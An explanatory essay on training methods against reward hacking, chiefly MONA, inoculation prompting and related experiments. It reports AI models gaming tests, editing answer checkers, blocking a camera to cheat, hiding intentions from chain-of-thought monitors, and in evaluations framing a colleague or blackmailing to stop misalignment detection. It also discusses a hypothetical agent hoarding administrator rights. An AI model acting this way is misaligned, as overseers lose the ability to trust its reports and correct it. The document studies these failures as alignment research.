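A team at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a precise training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare its objective with that of ordinary reinforcement learning. In each situation $s_t$, the ordinary method looks for the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_H\,\big]$$

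whereas MONA looks for the one that maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, such as a point for finishing the task, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes the sum of expected later rewards. Any concern for the future has to come from the overseer's forecast, which is why the name describes the optimisation as myopic and the approval as non-myopic.

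MONA is slightly broader than pure advance approval because the term $r^I$ lets an immediate result count toward the reward. In the experiments below, for example, part of the reward for writing a program comes from running the finished program.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways in which training can make an AI take account of the future. The designers can reward actions that they expect to be useful later, or the algorithm can discover which actions lead to high reward later. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from discovery, but discovery can produce strategies that nobody understands. If the AI is rewarded only for actions that the designers expect to be useful, training favours strategies that made sense to a person in advance.

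Theorem 3.1 of the paper states the difference formally, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows that leads from the agent's action, through the thing, to a reward that counts in the objective. For ordinary reinforcement learning there is a path to every later reward:

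$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

In the diagram, action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i$. When the ordinary agent chooses $a_i$, it has an incentive to control every state and reward from $s_i$ and $r_i$ to the end of the episode. For MONA, the paths from $a_i$ end at $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so the agent has an incentive to control $s_i$ and those two rewards, but none of the later states or rewards.

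In the migration, an ordinary agent has an incentive to secure administrator rights on Monday for use on Friday, if having them on Friday raises any reward. A MONA agent doesn't have this incentive, but it does have an incentive to influence the engineer's opinion of the current proposal, because it can gain by controlling $r^A_i$.

An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and isn't yet a motive in the trained AI. The proof relies on the arrows in a diagram of actions, states and rewards that doesn't include a neural network. A network could want to hold the rights on Friday and still earn full reward by proposing whatever scores best on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them. According to the blog post, an agent's goals also need not match its reward, because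 of goal misgeneralisation.

### Tests with programs, a camera and loans

In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores for each step in ordinary training and MONA. The methods differed only in whether later rewards also counted toward earlier steps.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The team used 649 problems for training and another 500 for evaluation,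 and ran each method with ten random seeds.

Ordinary training taught models to write correct but trivial tests. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who worked on the paper, gives the example of a test that checks only that an empty list produces zero, followed by a program that always returns zero. These models earned high rewards but did badly on independent tests they had never seen. The MONA models did better on those tests, despite earning less reward in training. They sometimes tried the trivial strategy too, but did not learn to prefer it.

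Filan asks why the model trained with MONA didn't write trivial tests, since a trivial test is still correct and should score just as well. Lindner's main answer is that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but the push towards good ones may have come from the scorer. Lindner considers this realistic, since a human overseer would also find it odd to see the same trivial test every time. If the overseer had no such preference, the model's existing habits would determine which tests it wrote.

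The second task allowed longer sequences of actions. In a small grid world based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The designers want it to push in one box, after which the camera ends the episode. But each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts only 0.01, so the agent scores higher if it first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes into the hole.

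For approval, the researchers used the expected future reward of a policy that never blocks the camera. That policy would stop after one box, so blocking the camera did not increase approval. They varied how many steps of later reward the agent took into account, from one to the full fifty. With one step, the agent behaved as intended. Once it counted enough steps to connect blocking the camera with the second box, it began to cheat, at first only from starting positions where the extra reward was close.

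Random errors in the approval did less harm than Lindner expected. The agent needed to look further ahead to make up for the errors, but Lindner recalls that it still did the job without cheating when it looked roughly five to fifteen steps ahead. Lindner calls random noise a fairly benign kind of error because it seldom favours every step of a hack, as a consistent bias in the overseer could.

These agents used an exact calculation instead of a neural network. The team also trained neural networks on the task, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data they released. The ordinary network blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA network never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

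In the third task, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary. Ordinary training produced decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, although the summaries never mentioned nationality. The team showed this by swapping the nationalities. Training with MONA did not produce this dependence.

All three tasks were designed to make cheating easy to find and recognise, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. The results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack when the overseer doesn't reward its first step. None of the tasks involved an agent gaining access or influence, though blocking a camera might count as escaping correction, and none tested what motives the trained agents had learned.

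### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the copy's reward as the approval for the summary. The decisions again came to depend on nationality. Training did not reward the model for cooperating with its own later steps, but the model could still learn which summaries led the frozen copy to a rewarded decision.

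This resembles automatically scoring steps by how much they raise the expected final reward. An outcome has the same effect whether it enters through the approval or flows back from the end of the task. Farquhar and colleagues therefore list a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The migration examples here are added for illustration.

| Source of the approval | In the migration | What can go wrong |
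|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | The engineer asks whether the rights would help her finish | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | She asks whether the rights would help the agent finish | She rejects good plans that she doesn't understand |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders estimate the chance of success with the rights | Traders foresee success without objecting to the means |
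| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The engineer takes over a test migration with the rights | The agent steers her into completing a hack unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | The agent completes the test migration itself | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the real task | The real result becomes the score | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

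The main experiments with language models used the second method. The team expects it to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have devised.

Heath began to test how well approval works when a program has to learn it. One small model predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to the cheating behaviour, and the difference between their predictions served as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The runs were short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so learned approval may still be unsafe. The result does show how much the original success depended on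 approval from a policy that already knew how to do the task properly.

Adding step scores to ordinary training doesn't provide the same protection. The agents that cheated in the main experiments received step scores too, but they were also rewarded for what followed each step. Such an agent has an incentive to find steps that look acceptable and lead to a high final reward, including steps whose real purpose the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for making money on a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers train the agent against the scanner. Ordinary training may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransom still brings in money. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless the overseer thought it was useful.

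The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. OpenAI similarly reports that models can learn to hide their intentions when training strongly penalises what they write in their chain of thought.

The argument against mixing the two signals is therefore strongest where the outcome reward favours something that the step scores penalise. In mathematics the two usually agree, and step labels helped. MONA also partly mixes them, because the code-writing step earned reward from running the tests. Some models raised that reward by writing programs that recognised each test and printed the expected answer, until the penalty for long programs outweighed the gain. Limiting the outcome reward to a single step keeps training from rewarding earlier steps that set up an exploit, but it doesn't make the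 reward harder to exploit within that step.

### What remains after the loop stops

Karnofsky and Byrnes agree that approving actions in advance would stop training from rewarding an AI for gaining power without the overseer's knowledge, but they disagree about how much danger would remain. Karnofsky accepts that an AI could still acquire an unintended goal and reason its way to seeking power, but he thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He sees a significant chance that this never becomes a serious problem under this kind of training, even if developers don't find a way to shape an AI's motives by working on its internals.

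Byrnes expects the AI to care about the future anyway, because this helps it predict audits. An engineer auditing a server migration plan scores it well if she expects the servers to run, and her expectations are often right, so an agent that wants running servers will tend to propose plans she likes. Training can therefore strengthen that desire, even though the servers start only after the score is final. It can also strengthen less welcome desires, as long as the plans they lead to are usually ones the auditor approves.

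Byrnes grants the objection that such an agent would sometimes accept a lower score now for a better result later, and that training would correct it. He worries about desires that are consistent with the audits throughout training and conflict with them only in unfamiliar circumstances. A sufficiently capable AI might succeed the first time it acted on such a desire, so the correction would come too late. He also suspects that the first set of values to predict reward well tends to persist, even if other values would predict it equally well.

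Byrnes worries more the longer the AI thinks between proposals. An AI that works privately for an hour on a single proposal gets better scores if it plans, pursues subgoals, invents new strategies and works out how the auditor will react. Those abilities would also help it pursue a long-term goal if it had one. If developers allow only a little hidden thinking, Byrnes no longer worries about a sudden betrayal, but he doubts that the AI would do much useful work.

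This argument shows that advance approval permits long-term motives, but not that they are likely, and Karnofsky's claim is about likelihood. Nobody in the dispute offers a measurement of it. One could train agents with MONA and then, outside training, offer them actions that would improve the real result but that they know an auditor would score lower. If the agents often took such actions, that would be evidence for Byrnes's view. Refusals would be harder to interpret, because the agents might only suspect a test.

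Byrnes bases his expectations on a kind of future AI that learns to predict how valuable situations are and uses an internal model of the world to plan, as he thinks people do. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to other designs. He is much more hopeful about an AI that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, with very little reinforcement learning, but he doubts that such an AI could be powerful enough to transform the world. If it did turn out to be safe, he would credit the imitation rather than the process supervision.

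Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree less about persuasion. Advance approval rewards an AI for overselling its proposals, and Byrnes expects this to include outright falsehoods where the auditor can't check. Karnofsky argues that overselling isn't the sort of habit that leads an AI to escape human control. Byrnes is inclined to agree, since getting a high score for a proposal is a much narrower aim than getting an auditor to help the AI escape. He still worries that an AI practised in influencing auditors might use the skill for something else.

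Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit within a single step, such as flattering or misleading the overseer. They argue that such hacks are easier to catch, because a single step gives the AI fewer ways to cheat and less chance to reach a situation no person has seen before. This depends on the size of the step. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. For a very capable AI, that step might be short.

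The team also concedes that a harmful series of steps could look best to the overseer at every stage. An agent might reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its later selves to its goals. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but an agent that otherwise does its job well might do it anyway. One commenter on the blog post compares MONA to an economic model in which each generation cares only about its own welfare. Such generations can still try to restrict what the next one does.

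### The cost in capability

Byrnes's stronger objection is that an AI trained this way might achieve very little. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who, before sending any email, sincerely believes that the world will end just before it goes out, and that the boss will then judge the email on how sensible it looked. Byrnes rejects the comparison with managing a person who doesn't care about the project, because even lazy or selfish employees know that someone will read the email and that they will have to deal with the reply.

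He gives three reasons to expect poor work. The first is that the auditor lacks the context the AI has built up. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. That could be the right question, but to reward it reliably, the auditor would have to distinguish it from thousands of similar questions that lead nowhere, and might have to redo much of the project first.

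The auditor also can't tell what the AI doesn't know. In another of his examples, an AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. It may already know the rule and have learned that such requests score well. Training can therefore favour requests for information that seem useful to the auditor, even if they wouldn't resolve the AI's uncertainty.

Some actions are good for reasons that no auditor can follow. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled expert players but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

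Two mathematical results about MONA show that advance approval isn't limited to copying the overseer. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is equally good. If it equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every situation, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both results assume accurate estimates of future reward, which an auditor often won't have, according to Byrnes's point about context.

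Lindner argues that, in practice, judging an idea is easier than inventing it. He often reads a student's research proposal and recognises a very good idea that he wouldn't have had himself. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks even move 37 is less of a problem than it seems, because Lee and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously once they saw it. Some of the openings that Go programs have discovered are harder to appreciate, but they often make sense to someone who looks about ten moves ahead, and a game typically lasts two hundred. Filan proposes training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to measure how far the trained program can surpass its judge. Lindner liked the idea but had no plans to run the experiment.

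According to the replies under the blog post, the overseer has context because it can see everything the agent has done so far. If the overseer mistakenly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the agent can go back at the next step, and the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row. For an agent using a computer, one reply also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many simple errors. This is a good answer for booking a table, but it is less convincing for the aeroplane, where the record of earlier steps might take weeks to understand.

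The overseer could have help judging a step, for example from other AIs that argue for and against it, or from a research project on its likely effects. This work would be done during training and wouldn't have to be repeated for every action the agent takes in use. It could make the overseer's approval better, but nobody has worked out how much effort it would take for an agent as capable as those now in use.

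MONA will almost always score lower than ordinary training on the reward that developers can see, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead. When a commenter asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked, Rohin Shah declined to speculate, but one reason given in the replies was that there was little serious reward hacking at the time for it to prevent. That reason is weaker now that researchers have found reward hacking in leading models, including GPT-5 in the puzzles of Helff and colleagues. Byrnes thinks MONA could leave the performance of today's AIs unchanged or even improve it, and expects severe losses only in much more capable ones.

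A shorter horizon doesn't always mean worse results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two paths, one giving rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in sequence and the other −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward or all three takes the better path, but an agent that counts the first two takes the worse one. The example is artificial, but because of it they could not prove a general rule about how much capability or safety a given horizon provides.

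### When the auditor approves of gaining power

Lindner expects the early steps of a reward hack to look odd to a person, who will score them lower even without knowing their purpose. This is plausible for a useless test or a box in front of a camera, but much less so for gaining administrator rights, since people often gain access, money and influence for good reasons.

Filan points out that MONA fails when the overseer foresees an action's benefit but not the harmful way it comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the benefit has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the benefit and the harm will refuse. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely foresee the benefit but miss the harm. This may be common for power-seeking actions, because an overseer can easily see that administrator rights help with a migration but needs much more foresight to see what else an agent could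 do with them.

If the engineer scores the permanent rights 0.9 and the temporary ones 0.8, MONA reinforces the permanent ones. In some cases it does so more readily than ordinary training. In the ten-step task, an ordinary agent hoarded access only if the bonus for each grant was above 0.11. A MONA agent would hoard for any bonus above zero, because it compares another grant only with a step of unrewarded work and ignores the later reward for finishing. But if the migration itself takes a single step, the MONA agent finishes as soon as it has the rights it needs, because finishing earns 1 and more access earns only 0.2. The ordinary agent collects nine grants first.

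The overseer can prevent the hoarding by scoring each action on how much it advances the task from the agent's current state, so that the agent earns approval for useful work but not for a second grant. Under ordinary training, scores based on future usefulness could make an agent treat means as ends. MONA avoids this if the estimates of usefulness are accurate. In the three-state example, a MONA agent at the instrumental goal moves on because moving on has a value of 18.9, compared with 16.8 for staying.

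Even accurate scores don't determine what the agent learns to want. MONA weakens one of the earlier motives, the wish to succeed by any means, when those means look worse to the overseer than the alternatives. It favours an agent that wants a high score for its current proposal, the narrower kind of fitness-seeker that Mallen thinks might be safer. But on every step where the engineer approves of access, an agent that likes access for its own sake scores just as well, and so does one that wants to keep the access rights for later use.

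The update formula is also unchanged, so the engineer's approval can strengthen a liking for power, just as working servers did in the example with two weights. If she approves a request to read the staff list on Monday and another to reset passwords on Tuesday, MONA doesn't reward the agent for planning to combine the two permissions. But the agent still has both, and each approval has strengthened whatever led it to ask.

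## Experiments that keep the behaviour fixed and change the reason

If each approval strengthens whatever led the agent to ask, approving the same request should teach the agent different things depending on why it asked. Researchers cannot swap one motive for another inside a language model without changing anything else, but they can edit the reasoning the model writes, the instructions it receives, or the documents it has read about a behaviour. Several groups have done this while training models on the same or nearly the same actions, and then tested how the models behave in other situations.

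### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass all the tests, the model has to write a special case that returns the wrong answer for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack.

The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time. They then drew ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. They also removed by hand two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning followed by an honest program.

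One copy of the model learned to imitate these examples with the original instruction still in place, and another learned to imitate them without it. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less often than the model had before training, while the second hacked more often, even though the training examples contained no hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the examples. Half of them mention the test cases, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning mentions that a test expects 20 from the numbers 10, 20 and 0 and discusses adding a condition to get around this, but the model then writes the ordinary function. The instruction accounts for such reasoning when it is present, but without it the model learns to reason this way unprompted. Most of the examples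 were less striking. Of ten that the researchers drew at random, seven looked innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

The same 146 examples affected other models differently. GPT-4o hacked more after training on them without the instruction, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before training, hacked less. For those two, the honest programs seem to have had more influence than the reasoning that came before them. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o-mini was only picking up hidden patterns in its own writing, because other models would probably not have responded to those patterns.

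The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the instruction to pass the tests at any cost produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. The ordinary training is a weak baseline because it kept that instruction, so it taught the model to hack when told to, and only weakly to hack in general. Training on hacks without the instruction had the largest effect.

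An imperfect judge probably doesn't explain the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge had to decide which was which. The effect was the same. A more serious gap is that nobody trained a model on the 146 programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the programs would be responsible. The researchers agreed that this comparison would be valuable.

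Even if the reasoning caused the result, the model may not have acquired a new hidden motive. It may have learned to write more about passing tests and then given answers that fit what it had just written, as language models tend to. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment more cautiously in *Inoculation Prompting*, as a case where removing the context that explains a behaviour leads to more reward hacking.

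The equivalent in the migration would be an agent that thinks at length about keeping permanent administrator rights and then asks for eight-hour rights. An overseer who scores only the request would approve it, and the approval could make that line of thought more common. The agent might act on it in a later job. But the experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the researchers say its mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

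### The same insecure code, with and without a request

An earlier experiment kept the model's answers the same and changed the user's request. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, they praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers.

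As a control, Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as showing students what vulnerable code looks like. These models showed no broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that such a request accounts for the flaws without implying bad intentions, so training on the code need not make the model more malicious in general.

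This is strong evidence that context changes what a model learns from a given answer, but weaker evidence about motives. The two sets of answers have the same text, but they are not really the same act. An assistant that gives a teacher the flawed examples she asked for helps her, while one that hides the same flaws in a customer's program harms the customer. Similarly, taking permanent rights because the engineer said to is different from taking them unasked, and the engineer could tell which had happened from the log without knowing anything about the agent's motive.

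The control models also gave misaligned answers when questions resembled their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and confirmed that misaligned answers to ordinary questions were close to zero. They then put the same questions inside a message that resembled the training requests, with a remark about preparing class materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate. Averaged over seven training runs, 7.1% of answers to these messages were misaligned. One model, asked for its thoughts on gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions.

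The harmless explanation did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1, but it confined some of it to situations that look like training. The same test produced only 0.3% misaligned answers in GPT-4o, so the size of this remaining effect depends on the model.

### Permission to hack

Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, bears more directly on what a model learns from reward, because it used reinforcement learning. A model that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. In another version of the training, the prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack and earned reward for it, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90% in tests that did not include the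 permissive prompt.

This is inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. The reward was as faulty as before, and the model exploited it as thoroughly, but doing so no longer went against the developers' wishes. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that models learn from their original training text to associate reward hacking with bad character, and that permission to exploit the reward breaks this association.

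The timing of the permission mattered. When the team added the permissive prompt to finished episodes and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent. This may be because the model had produced those episodes without permission to hack, and so still reasoned about hacking as something forbidden. If so, changing the prompt left the original reasons in the text, much as it did in the GPT-4o-mini experiment.

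In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and allowed two hacks: ending the program before the tests run, and returning the expected outputs directly. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight of them from conversations in which another model is used to draw out bad behaviour. Five ordinary runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with permission to hack scored about the same as runs that never learned to hack.

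Another replication in 2026, using several open models, reproduced the hacking reliably but the wider misalignment only inconsistently, and Jose and Stastny note that it found no measurable benefit from inoculation. The inoculation test trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six prompts. It also used a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and later runs suggested that this penalty reduces misalignment, which would leave less for inoculation to prevent. The failure therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it shows that the result depends on conditions nobody has fully identified.

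### How an explanation could weaken an update

Tan and colleagues suggest that if the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, the model predicts an example of that behaviour better, so training on it creates less pressure to change the model in general.

In the earlier example with two weights, one rewarded migration raised the agent's liking for power by 0.116. Now suppose that the prompt tells the agent it may take any access it wants, and that this raises its logit from 1.2 to 4.2. The probability becomes 0.985, and the same reward raises the liking for power by only

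$$0.5 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.985) \approx 0.007$$

The update is about a sixteenth of its previous size. The agent also still responds strongly to the prompt, so it would take the rights almost every time someone repeated that permission.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. A training prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from each of three sets of examples that cause it. A prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the flaws in the code had no such effect.

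A prompt can get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against learning to speak Spanish about as well as telling it directly that it speaks Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, was less effective.

The malicious prompt gives the model a terrible reason for the behaviour, yet the model still behaves better once the prompt is removed, so inoculation doesn't depend on giving a good reason. If Tan and colleagues are right, it works because the prompt accounts for the behaviour. Inoculation can therefore limit how far a bad lesson spreads, but this is different from teaching an agent to take access only because a task needs it.

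Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar pattern in four kinds of task. In one, they trained a model on programs that pass the visible test but fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and hacked less than after ordinary training. Unrelated instructions, such as which programming language to avoid, were much less effective.

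They also measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four tests, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The main coding model was an exception, since none of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they still reduced the hacking it learned. The prompts may have made hacks more likely, but not likely enough to appear. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the mechanism. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a task about flattering the user, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

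Recontextualisation, a related method, also changes the prompt between generating an answer and training on it. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, developers collect answers written under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on them under instructions that allow it. The model learns to behave well even when it has permission to misbehave. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, researchers made the opposite change, collecting answers under an instruction that encouraged hacking and training on them under a neutral one. The resulting model hacked more.

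### Where the protection gives way

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated model can still misbehave when something reminds it of the training prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of trials when a question had the same format as those examples. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role-play, models from most runs almost never did so when tested without a system prompt. Repeating the inoculation prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back.

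These experiments trained models to imitate examples, often written by another model. The inoculation prompt triggered misalignment less often when the training more closely resembled Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, the prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers to other questions, compared with 21.6% when the false answers came from a different model.

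Dubiński and colleagues also made a comparison close to the one missing from the GPT-4o-mini experiment. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false trivia answers, with the reasoning behind them either included or deleted. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. When they later repeated the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained with the reasoning, and 6.3% if it had been trained on the answers alone. The final answers in training were identical, so the written reasoning caused the difference. A second model showed the same effect more weakly.

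In both experiments the reason was written in the text, where training could act on it directly. Neither experiment shows what happens when two models write the same reasoning and the same answer but have different hidden motives.

Inoculation during reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at the task itself. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, which the models could edit. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then rewarded it for passing the check. It ended up cheating in more than 96% of cases. When the training prompt told it to use the loophole, it hardly cheated once that instruction was removed. But its ability to solve the puzzles properly dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

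Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method tried. A penalty for detected cheating also preserved more of the model's ability than inoculation did. When developers can find the bad behaviour, stopping the reward for it seems better than inoculation.

A benchmark that compared several remedies supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could hack by replacing the function that tested its program. Without any remedy, the model learned to hack on about 79% of test problems. Inoculation gave modest and unreliable protection. In some runs the model rarely hacked afterwards, while in others it learned the hack almost completely. The inoculation wording that protected best against hacking also harmed performance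 the most. Penalising hacks kept the rate at about zero when the detector was perfect.

In another experiment on the benchmark, the researchers discarded every successful hack from training, again with a perfect detector. Hacking still rose gradually to 0.9%. Some of the remaining programs solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the tests, and training kept rewarding them because they were correct. This resembles the GPT-4o-mini result, except that the unwanted tendency was visible in the program itself. A migration agent that does the job properly but also tries to get past every access restriction would earn its reward in the same way.

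The two reinforcement-learning tests measured whether the hacking itself persists under ordinary prompts, whereas Anthropic's study measured what else the model learns from hacking. A prompt could fail to stop the hacking and still prevent the sabotage, so the benchmark's weak result doesn't contradict the 75% to 90% reduction.

### Reasons a model learns by reading

A prompt has to be present during training, but developers might prefer to give a model the right understanding beforehand, so that it draws the right lesson from later rewards. What a model has read can influence its conduct. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking but never demonstrated it. In the largest model, documents describing Claude as prone to hacking raised the hacking rate from 4.7%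 to 9.1%, and documents saying it never hacks lowered the rate to 3.5%.

Most of these differences shrank after further training of the kind developers normally give their models. But one test suggests that a difference can persist even when it barely shows in the models' behaviour. After some ordinary training, models from the different groups all showed very little reward-seeking. Hu and colleagues then trained them all on tasks that rewarded hacking, with the same reward for each group. The groups differed only in the documents they had been trained on earlier, and those trained on pro-hacking documents came to seek reward considerably more than the others.

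Jose and Stastny tried to use this influence to prevent misalignment. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix faults. The model seemed convinced, since it defended the idea when challenged and rated its own hacks more favourably than before. But when they then rewarded it for hacking, it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the highest score among runs without the documents was 0.36. Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model behave worse in one of the tests.

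Yet documents could steer what the model learned when they linked hacking to something it didn't already associate with hacking. In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning, models given these documents justified moral choices by their consequences much more often, while models without them did not. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested one model and one set of tasks, and they say that more or better documents might work.

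The result means that the migration agent's agreement is poor evidence of understanding. The agent might keep saying, even under pressure, that it takes administrator rights only because jobs need them, and still learn a different motive from being rewarded for taking them.

### The tests that involve power

Most of these experiments measured cheating on code or offensive answers to questions, but two tests in the replications of Anthropic's study involve power. In the first, which concerns influence, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the compliance rules. It could frame a colleague for an invented violation. In the second, which concerns freedom from correction, the model learns that the company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could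 use to blackmail someone into stopping the installation.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that learned to hack, especially those without permission to, did worse than models that didn't on most of the ten scores. The models that had read the favourable documents did worse than ordinary hackers on all ten, including both tests of power. So in that model, rewarding hacks increased a kind of power-seeking, and the size of the increase depended on the context in which the model learned to hack.

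The other replication found power-seeking more often, but did not find that permission to hack reduced it. After learning to hack from hints in the prompt, its 32-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 27% of trials. A smaller model that had learned about the hacks from documents did so in up to 65%. Across the six training prompts, rates of both framing and blackmail were highest after training with prompts that permitted or encouraged hacking. Anthropic's result would predict the opposite. The difference could be chance, because each prompt had only one run and the margins of error were wide.

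Neither test identifies the motive behind the power-seeking. Expanding the trading programme would raise the assistant's returns as well as its influence, so a model may frame its colleague to gain influence for its own sake or only to trade more profitably. The model's written reasoning might not reveal the motive either. A reader who experimented with one of the second replication's trained models deleted everything the model had written before its answer, and the model still hacked in all 20 attempts.

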